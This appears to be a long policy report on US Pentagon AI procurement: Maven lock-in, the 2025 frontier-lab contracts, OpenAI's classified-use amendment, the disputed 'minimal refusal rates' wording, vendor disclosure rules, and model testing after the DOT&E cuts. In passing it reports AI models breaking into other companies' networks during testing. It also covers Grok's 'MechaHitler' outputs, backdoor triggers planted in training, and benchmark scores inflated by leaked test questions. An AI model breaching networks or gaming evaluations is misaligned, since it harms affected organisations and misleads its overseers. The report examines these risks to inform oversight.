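The Air Force tried building an AI tool itself. In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the military's unclassified network. The chatbot ran on Dark Saber, a software platform the laboratory had developed in Rome, New York, and users paid nothing extra for it. NIPRGPT had an authorization to operate, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). It attracted 80,000 users in three months and 700,000 by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

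In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot site that began with Gemini. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes the Gemini model as a special version cleared for controlled unclassified information. The Air Force shut down its in-house tool, NIPRGPT, on December 31, months earlier than planned. An internal memo obtained by DefenseScoop linked the closure to "the conclusion of the current contract", which suggests that even the in-house tool relied partly on a contractor.

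The Air Force said publicly that it was shutting down NIPRGPT because the chatbot had served its purpose. A spokesperson called it a "pathfinder" and said that data on its use had informed the Pentagon's wider approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote that the service was phasing out older AI systems and simplifying what it offered, ExecutiveGov reports.

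*Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had more than a million users by February 2026. It grew faster than NIPRGPT, but the Pentagon offered GenAI.mil to its whole workforce and Hegseth pushed them to use it, while the Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025. The user counts also don't show which chatbot gave better answers.

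A commercial model can lose much of its value inside a government network. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox. In July, a Pentagon team was training sailors to build agents, so access may vary.

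NIPRGPT weakens the claim that the government lacks the staff to field useful AI software quickly. But it is not evidence that the laboratory could have trained a model to rival Gemini, which is much harder than building a chatbot platform.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is dependence on one supplier because replacing it would cost too much or take too long. With Maven, the concern is mainly about Palantir's platform. Such a platform has to convert every feed into a common form, so that a truck in a drone video and the same truck in a radar image can appear as one object on the map. Users then build reports, alerts and access rules around those objects. If the supplier owned the structure connecting the records, the Pentagon could find it hard to switch even if it owned every record. A new supplier would have to rebuild that structure and retrain the users.

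Stanley said in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, and the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the main platform for command and control, that "would lock them in for a decade." The Army has gone further, merging 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir. The U.S. Army (2025) defends the agreement as more efficient, and Reuters values it at up to $10 billion.

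The Pentagon's answer rests partly on ownership. A Marine Corps message from October describes Maven as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that holds Pentagon-owned data and interfaces (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Owning the interfaces would help, because other suppliers' products connect through them. But when the Pentagon announced the $795 million increase, it said the money was for "software licenses", and owners do not normally pay for licenses to their own software. Most likely, the government owns its data and its installation while Palantir owns the underlying software.

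The public contract record does not list the rights the government bought. It does show that the Army did not use commercial-item procedures, so the standard clauses of ordinary procurement probably apply. Those clauses would give Palantir a strong claim to whatever it built with its own money.

Palantir told DefenseScoop that it "is proud to support our armed forces" and referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon. A Pentagon official declined to discuss the transfer of oversight, citing operations security. Elsewhere, Palantir says its software works with models from many suppliers, and it has published examples of other firms' products feeding data into Maven.

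Events in 2026 support Palantir's claim about language models. Michael warned in the spring that connecting new models to classified systems took a lot of work, but by September he said that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. The switch shows that the Pentagon can replace a model inside Palantir's software, but it is no evidence that it could replace the software itself. Being able to change models easily is one more reason to keep the software.

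The best defense of the arrangement is that the old one wasted staff time. Stanley has said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Any platform that fixes this has to connect to almost everything, which makes it hard to remove. The Pentagon could still make leaving easier by buying the right to give Palantir's data structures to a competitor and by rehearsing the transfer. It can place orders under the present contract until May 2029, and its bargaining position will weaken as more commands depend on Maven.

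## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies since 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a variety of missions (CDAO, 2025). CDAO said it chose such companies because they build the most advanced models and lead efforts to deal with the risks, so the Pentagon was buying their knowledge of those risks as well as their software.

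The $200 million was a ceiling. OpenAI's award, an other transaction agreement for a prototype, came with just under $2 million at signing.

The terms stayed mostly hidden until September 2026, when the news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments through a freedom of information lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes many of the documents as heavily redacted. Only one document, from OpenAI, covers use on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

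### What the four companies agreed to do

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses range from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". This broad purpose suits a technology whose uses nobody can list in advance, but it gives testers no standard for judging whether a prototype has failed. The Army's augmented-reality headset had the same problem four years after its contract was awarded. The lack of a standard matters because these prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

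Under the information-sharing clause, the Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies in turn brief officials on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis or operation as a game.

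Much of this should make the products safer, because developers cannot test for military tasks they have never seen, and the datasets could show where a model fails. But if a company refines its model on the same examples that officials later use to evaluate it, the model may score well only because it was trained on them. A withheld test set would prevent this, although the Pentagon manual that requires one did not cover generative AI when it was issued.

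The companies also advise the Pentagon on strategy. Google's agreement calls on it to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", and all four companies give feedback on the Pentagon's plans for adopting frontier models. Officials would struggle to plan for next year's models without asking the companies building them. Because the four compete, officials can discount advice that happens to favor one company's product. It is harder to correct for a bias that all four share, and all four gain if the Pentagon adopts more AI sooner.

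Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. She thinks it casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use. The clauses don't prove her point, since a company can work closely with a customer and still refuse some requests, but they make it harder to describe the companies as distant vendors who don't know what the military wants.

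### Risk forecasting by the sellers

The contracts provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of their own future models. The contracts describe frontier labs as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and the exercises as a way for the Pentagon to avoid strategic surprise.

Before a model is released, its developer is usually the only party that has worked with it at length. The Pentagon has a 30-day target for fielding new models, so a warning after release may come too late to change anything.

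Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that the labs have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts, and that they favor risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She calls self-reporting a conflict of interest. The labs do have an incentive to report selectively, because warning of an arms race gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI, and disclosing that a model misreads intelligence summaries gives it a reason to buy less.

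Khlaaf also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Those incidents are strong evidence that the developers cannot foresee what their models will do. They are weaker evidence that developers hide bad news, since both companies disclosed them.

Officials can reasonably use forecasts to decide what to test, but it would be dangerous to treat them as test results. The Intercept reports no arrangement for anyone outside the companies to check the forecasts, though the redacted passages could describe one.

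### OpenAI's February amendment

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment allowing the Pentagon to use its models on classified networks. Anthropic had refused a similar deal without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called his company's deal "definitely rushed".

Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the system. They can go to combatant commands, which run operations, and to the services' component commands and theater-level units. Engineers who sit beside users can notice failures that a remote supplier would miss, and OpenAI counts them as a safeguard. But their job is also to make the system succeed, and an engineer who reports that a command is misusing it is reporting the people he or she was sent to help. If units come to rely on these engineers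 in combat, the law would also let the engineers take part in operational tests that otherwise exclude the maker's staff.

The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The heading could refer to OpenAI monitoring how the military uses the model, the military supervising OpenAI, or routine monitoring for outages. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence of a difference between the companies, because those documents don't include Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements.

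### The "minimal refusal rates" wording

One of the released documents, an updated OpenAI contract labeled P00003, requires OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A model refuses when it declines a user's request because of its training or the filters around it.

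Whether OpenAI agreed to those words is in dispute. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the refusal wording was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

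OpenAI's denial is categorical. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the executed contract does not contain it. By his account the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to take it out. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI, which is a narrower claim because it leaves out earlier versions. Neither side gave The Intercept the executed text. (The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, which is worth knowing but does not affect what the documents contain.)

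The February 6 signature shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003, but not which one. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon asked for the wording. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the text under it.

The request may have had a legitimate purpose. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, so it would be useless to a planner with a lawful order to do that work. Khlaaf takes the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards", which is possible, but the phrase contains no number and no description of the requests it covers. A model could meet it by answering only legitimate military questions, or by answering everything. To tell the two apart, testers would have to try both proper and improper requests and report the refusal rate for each.

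### What a lawful-use clause allows

Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth, in his January 2026 strategy, ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the military use a product for any purpose the law allows. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*).

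The Pentagon's position rests on a serious principle, which is that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, not unelected suppliers. Commanders also cannot plan an operation around a usage policy that a company may rewrite next month. Even Khlaaf, who wants far more scrutiny of military AI, told The Intercept that she was worried about private companies making wartime decisions that should belong to the state.

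A lawful use of AI can still be a bad idea. No statute forbids an officer from relying on a model that is wrong about some type of vehicle a fifth of the time. Companies set some usage limits for ethical reasons and others because they know the product is unreliable, and a contract clause allowing any lawful use removes both. The military can accept that only if someone else checks whether the product is fit for the use.

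OpenAI claims to have accepted a lawful-use clause while keeping its own limits on how its models are used. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company also published some of the contract language, including an addition on surveillance that it announced on March 2 after further talks with the Pentagon, but the limits in that language are narrower than the red lines.

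| Subject | Limit in the published contract language | What it adds to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Little, since it does not apply where no rule requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Little, for the same reason |
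| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | Probably something, since agencies can buy some data without a warrant |
| Domestic law enforcement | Only as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law | Almost nothing |

A contract limit that only repeats the law is still useful to the supplier, because unlawful use by the Pentagon would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate it. Without such a clause, the company would have to leave the matter to courts, inspectors and Congress. But the right is only useful if OpenAI finds out about the violation, and the Pentagon's lawyers may well disagree that there was one.

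OpenAI also claims that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the rules would not loosen the limits. This would add to what the law already requires. The published language only partly supports this claim. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The limit on directing weapons refers to law, regulation and policy without a date, and readers would normally take "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of use. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

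The date matters most for Pentagon policy, because the Pentagon writes that policy itself and Hegseth's new board can waive it. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, warns that this power to waive rules is growing while retirements, buyouts and layoffs reduce the number of staff who are supposed to use it wisely.

The surveillance addition is the best of the published limits. It bars deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data, which might include location records from phone apps. OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. But the addition applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover Americans whose data turns up in a search aimed at foreigners.

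### How OpenAI says it enforces its limits

OpenAI relies on technical controls and its own staff as well as the contract. It runs the models in the cloud, never on devices in the field. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls around the model. These include classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable. OpenAI staff with security clearances, including safety researchers, monitor and improve the system. The company says it will not supply models with the guardrails off.

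These controls could matter more than the contract wording, because a filter can block even a lawful request. But each has a weakness. A model in a data center could still direct a weapon over a working link. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board, which is a fair point about a drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its signals. A classifier processes the text of a request, which may not show whether the people on a list are Americans or why an analyst wants to know about them. The cleared staff can see only what the military shows them.

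Anthropic's experience suggests that suppliers may not always know how the military uses their products. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike on the Iranian school. OpenAI may know more about how its products are used, but outsiders cannot confirm this while the oversight section stays secret. An earlier Intercept article, *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, complained that Americans had to take the word of OpenAI and Hegseth.

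OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, disputes the comparison with Anthropic. It says Anthropic's classified model already had refusals, classifiers and engineers on site, and that the contract explicitly banned mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons with no human involved. Thezvi relied partly on private sources and had not seen the contract, so his account is weaker evidence than its text would be.

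OpenAI's discretion over its filters also still conflicts with Hegseth's demand for models without usage limits. The published language does not establish whether OpenAI must remove a filter that blocks a lawful request during an operation. OpenAI's strongest leverage is that it runs the system, while the Pentagon's is that it can switch to another supplier.

### The May 2026 agreements

That threat became more credible in May, when the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from seven companies on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a move from pilots to day-to-day use. Three of the seven firms it calls "new" had held Pentagon AI contracts since 2025. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals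 With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* lists SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which Elon Musk runs. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the government.

Having seven suppliers reduces the damage if one withdraws. It also gives each company less power to refuse a use or insist on strict limits, because six competitors are already cleared to take over some of its work. But more suppliers also means more testing, since results for one company's model show little about another's, and each model will change several times a year. The May announcement was about access to technology, and it is unclear from the available accounts who would test each model before commands rely on it.

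### What suppliers must now disclose

The Pentagon's most detailed public demand for information from AI suppliers is its guidance on buying "unbiased" language models, which its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued on October 20, 2026. The guidance implements President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: one for choosing which disclosures to require, one for telling bidders what to submit, and one for the contract itself. Officials may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the order is mandatory.

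The list of disclosures comes from a White House budget office memo by Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. For every language model they buy, agencies must ask for four things:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report bad outputs

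For some uses, an agency may ask for more, such as the hidden instructions that steer the model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, and the methods and results of the supplier's bias tests. It can also ask about training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and anything a reseller has added to the developer's model.

The contract template gives the Pentagon some means of enforcing these demands. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to the trade site MeriTalk, and the guidance also applies to subcontractors. Compliance is a material term, so the Pentagon can end a contract if the supplier refuses to fix a problem.

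A program office could use some of these disclosures for safety. A list of blocked outputs would show a commander in advance where a model is likely to refuse. Vought also allows agencies to use the information more broadly when they compare bids. But the disclosures are mostly self-reported. Hickok (2026) criticizes the budget office memo for allowing vendors to evaluate their own products and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The law firm Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo does not bar the purchase of any model. It only requires information about how suppliers built, trained and modified their models.

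Neutrality is also hard to define for military work. In the R Street Institute's article, a critic of Hegseth's separate order for "objectivity" benchmarks asked what "objectivity" means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. A model that passes every test of political balance could still do both tasks badly.

The memo has two larger gaps for the military. Vought exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to follow the memo for them where practicable. The mandatory disclosures therefore probably don't cover models on classified networks, though they do cover a chatbot that drafts personnel letters. He also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where they can, whereas the Pentagon's testing manual tells testers to seek contractual access to them. An official who buys a language model for office work can now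 cite White House guidance as a reason not to ask for the weights.

### Who should test the models

The argument over testing began within weeks of the 2025 awards. In *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop reports asking CDAO what it had done to establish that the four companies' models could be trusted for military work. An official replied that the Pentagon would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work and was using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but would not elaborate.

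Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of CDAO, thought this was a missed opportunity. He wanted officials to state plainly that they would work with the companies to understand their testing, though he did not expect them to reveal sensitive details and did not object to experiments. He said that when he ran the center, he felt he owed the public an account of how it tested AI. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, because with the weights the government could do much more than query the models from outside.

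DefenseScoop asked four companies about model weights. An Anthropic official said, "We do not share our model weights." The other three companies did not respond.

Khlaaf also argued that safety-critical and military systems have always needed an independent assessment to substantiate a company's claims, and that the contracts had come too quickly for a proper one. Based on the public results, she thought the models would probably fail the usual standards for critical military uses. She argued that even experiments carry risks. If the military trains a model further on secret data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by studying the model's answers. An attacker could also plant a hidden trigger during training that later changes the model's behavior. Office work feeds into operations, so small errors in summaries or code can accumulate until they affect a decision about using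 force.

As an example of a supplier's power over its model, she cited Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had recently praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". She attributed this to a change xAI had made to the chatbot's instructions. The incident is good evidence that a supplier can alter a model's behavior overnight without retraining it, which would leave any earlier test out of date.

The companies can reasonably reply that they know how they trained their models, can examine the weights, and see failures across millions of civilian users. A government tester without this information may spend months finding a flaw that the developer could have pointed out in an afternoon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has argued that the military has historically used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026).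 If he is right, soldiers go without tools that might help them while the military waits for independent tests.

That reply is persuasive about who should take part in testing but much less so about who should judge the results, because the developer may know its model best without necessarily knowing the military work it will be used for. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it conducts "rigorous safety testing", and cited an international certification and its good scores on public rankings for resisting manipulation and avoiding false statements. The certification covers how a company manages AI, and the rankings use general tests. Neither is evidence that Claude can summarize intercepted radio traffic accurately enough for an officer to act on it.

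Shanahan proposed that the companies share their internal tests and benchmarks and that the government be able to run its own. Khlaaf would presumably want the government to test first and to have a veto. Under either approach, the Pentagon needs testers who understand the models well enough to disagree with the people who built them.

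## The Scale AI testing contract and the cuts at the Pentagon's own testing office

In February 2024, well over a year before the Pentagon signed its contracts with the four frontier AI companies, CDAO hired Scale AI to help it work out how to test models like theirs. Scale AI is a San Francisco firm that sells training data to AI developers. In May 2025, Hegseth cut most of the civilian staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing authority. Both the contract and the cuts affect whether anyone other than a model's developer has the skill and independence to judge the model.

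### What CDAO hired Scale to do

The contract was for one year, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing and evaluating large language models*. Scale was to write benchmarks for military uses of language models, such as organizing the findings of after-action reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers or grading rules, used to compare models. In its press release, Scale AI said it would build the benchmarks into its own testing platform and support CDAO's testing strategy. The announcement gave no price (Demarest, 2024, *Scale AI to evaluate large language models for Pentagon*).

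Besides writing test questions, Scale would prepare a model card for each model. Officials wanted to automate as much of the testing as possible, so that as soon as a new model arrived, they would have a rough idea of where it was likely to fail. Eventually, a model in use was supposed to alert CDAO if it was used on subjects outside those it had passed tests on. This last aim was the most ambitious, because language models often sound just as fluent when they are wrong.

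There is little public evidence of what Scale's testing contract produced. The 2024 reports don't name the models Scale would test or give the score a model would need for military use. Ten months into the contract, the Pentagon's main manual for operational testing of AI still excluded generative AI because test procedures had not matured. This is only weak evidence about Scale's work, since such manuals take a long time to write and approve. In May 2026, Scale's head of defense business announced a much larger agreement with CDAO (Harris 2026, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*). The announcement lists the products on offer but does not mention the testing framework or its results.

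### How tests on withheld data work

Withholding data is fairly simple for image recognition. To test software that picks out cats and dogs, an engineer trains it on millions of pictures but holds back a varied set of others. People have labeled the withheld pictures too, so the engineer can run the software on them and count its mistakes.

Language is harder to test because a question may have many acceptable answers. As DefenseScoop explains, a model might give five replies that are all broadly accurate but whose wording gives them different meanings. Scale planned to have people inside the Pentagon write questions along with good answers. Several layers of reviewers would then check that each answer was as good as could be expected from a person in the military. Scale would put the questions to the models only after this review.

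All this work loses much of its value if the questions leak. Suppose a model can answer 70 percent of the questions on a test without having seen them, but 30 percent of the questions were in its training data and it answers those perfectly. It gets 30 points from the leaked questions and 49 from the rest (70 percent of 70), for a score of 79 percent. That is higher than the score of a model that has seen none of the questions and has a true accuracy of 75 percent.

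In general, a model with true accuracy *a* that has seen a share *s* of the questions will score *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*, so weak models gain the most. The same leak would raise the score of a model with 95 percent accuracy by only 1.5 points, to 96.5 percent, and the gap between the good model and the mediocre one would shrink from 25 points to 17.5.

Testers can look for a leak by writing many new questions of the same difficulty and comparing scores on the old and new questions. A nine-point gap could easily be chance with 100 questions in each set, but almost certainly not with 1,000.

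A test set can also leak through the testing itself. A tester who queries a closed model on its developer's servers has to send the developer the questions, and the developer may keep them. Even if the developer never trains on them, its engineers may learn which subjects the military tests and improve the model on those. CDAO could limit the damage by running the tests on computers the developer cannot monitor, or by retiring questions after a few uses and paying someone to keep writing new ones.

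### How many trials a low failure rate requires

Suppose a commander wants 95 percent confidence that a tool fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure would be 0.999 to the power *n*. Testers need 2,995 trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5 percent, so that a clean record is unlikely to be luck. If the tool fails once, they need more than 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim.

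Smaller tests are easy to pass by luck. A tool that fails three times in 1,000, triple the commander's limit, would complete 300 trials without a failure about 41 percent of the time.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the intended use. Three thousand frames of the same truck from one drone video are closer to one trial than to 3,000. If the commander wants the same assurance separately for desert, snow and city streets, the testers need about 3,000 trials in each.

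Someone usually has to judge every answer a language model gives in testing. If an experienced officer took five minutes over each one, 3,000 answers would take 250 hours, and a new version of the model might arrive soon afterward. This is a good reason to automate the grading, as CDAO planned, and to hire a company that already employs many people to label data.

### Scale's other business

Scale was selling AI to the Pentagon before it became a tester. In 2022 it won an agreement worth nearly $250 million to give federal agencies access to its technology, Demarest reports. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CDAO's forerunner, issued the agreement.

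In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale to build a prototype of Thunderforge, a tool to help officers plan campaigns, test battle scenarios and anticipate threats, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). The tool uses large language models, simulations and war games played by AI agents. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that Scale leads the project, works with Anduril and Microsoft, and is starting with the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office to Silicon Valley, awarded the contract. It hired Scale both to create and to test parts of the system, GovCon Wire's *Meet Thunderforge* (2025) reports. Developers normally test their own work, so this arrangement is unremarkable if someone else also tests Thunderforge before commanders use it to plan a war.

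Scale's largest agreement is with CDAO. It was signed in September 2025 with a ceiling of $100 million, which rose to $500 million eight months later, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026). Any part of the Pentagon can use it to buy any Scale product without a new competition, and CDAO pays some of the cost. The products include labeled data, a platform on which government staff can adapt, test and run generative AI models, and Donovan, a tool that draws on large amounts of text and other data to help operators make decisions. Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg Government that the department had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract (*Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal*, 2026). Scale also has a part in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, according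 to *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026).

The company also has close ties to the developers whose models it might test. When it won the Thunderforge contract, it was supplying training data to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal, a major step in U.S. military automation*. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the seven companies whose technology the Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to use on classified networks. Meta is not, but in June 2025 it bought 49 percent of Scale in non-voting shares, which gave it a large financial stake in a company that may evaluate its rivals.

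If the testing contract ended after a year as planned, it was over before the Thunderforge award and before Meta bought its stake in Scale. Those two interests can only have affected the work if CDAO extended the contract or kept using Scale's benchmarks. But the 2022 agreement and Scale's ties to developers already existed when the contract was announced. DefenseScoop listed Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Scale's partners that day.

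None of this is evidence that Scale ever skewed a result, but its interests could affect a test without any cheating. Someone has to choose the tasks in a benchmark and decide how strictly to grade them. A company that sells a planning tool will naturally think of the planning tasks the tool was built for, and may overlook those it does badly. Scale's role in training adds another risk. If the same company writes secret test questions for the Pentagon and training examples for OpenAI, it has to keep the two apart, or the 79 percent score becomes a real possibility. Neither the reports on the 2024 contract nor Scale's 2026 announcement describes a barrier between them. CDAO could reduce the risk by keeping the final questions itself and having a second team regrade a sample of the answers.

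### The case for a specialist tester

Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, said when announcing the contract that testing would help the Pentagon understand the strengths and limits of generative AI "so it can be deployed responsibly". The company calls itself the leading testing partner for frontier AI companies. If so, it has seen many more models fail than a government office with access to only one or two. Writing a good test question takes much the same skill as writing a good training example, and Scale already had the staff and software to do this in bulk. It has also worked with civilian testers at the Commerce Department on a chemistry benchmark.

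Some people with no stake in Scale make a similar argument about contractors in general. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, valued the expert contractors who supported DOT&E because testing a complex weapon takes unusual knowledge. "These are people you can't just grab off the street," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

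However, the contractors LaPlante named were the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and MITRE. IDA is a nonprofit that runs a federally funded research center and supplies analysis to DOT&E. It does not sell the Pentagon a planning tool. In principle, then, the Pentagon has another way to hire scarce expertise. It is less clear whether IDA could have matched Scale on language models in 2024, because most of the people who had worked on them were at commercial companies.

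Hiring Scale was still better than relying on developers alone. Even an outside company with mixed interests can catch problems that a developer misses or would rather not mention. But CDAO needed enough in-house expertise to question what Scale delivered, and the Pentagon was about to lose many of its most experienced independent testers.

### The cuts at DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute. His order limited the office to 30 civilians and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (2026). On June 30, 2026, GAO published an audit of the effects. The auditors had reviewed staffing data and documents, and interviewed officials from DOT&E and other Pentagon offices. Their table of authorized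 civilian posts gives these figures:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (summed from the rows) | 89 | 30 | 45 |

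The office lost two-thirds of these posts in a month and later regained a quarter of what it had lost. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size, but the land warfare group has five posts, down from nineteen.

Other accounts of the same audit give a higher starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 civilian positions before the cut, 106 of them filled. The table may leave out positions in units that DOT&E abolished, which would explain the difference. Either way, the office had 30 authorized civilian positions after the order.

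The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight also fell. It had stayed between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then dropped from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO's auditors found several reasons for the removals. Some programs had finished testing, others had been canceled or merged, and in other cases DOT&E decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. The staff cuts may have contributed to the drop, but it's unclear how much, because the public accounts don't break down the removals by reason.

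*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), uses a narrower count that covers only operational testing. By that count, the list fell from 251 programs to 152. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, was among the weapons removed.

Even with the shorter list, the number of programs for each post in the table rose from about three before the cuts to almost four in January 2026. This is a crude measure of workload, because the count of posts includes administrative staff and leaves out military officers.

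### What the staff told the auditors

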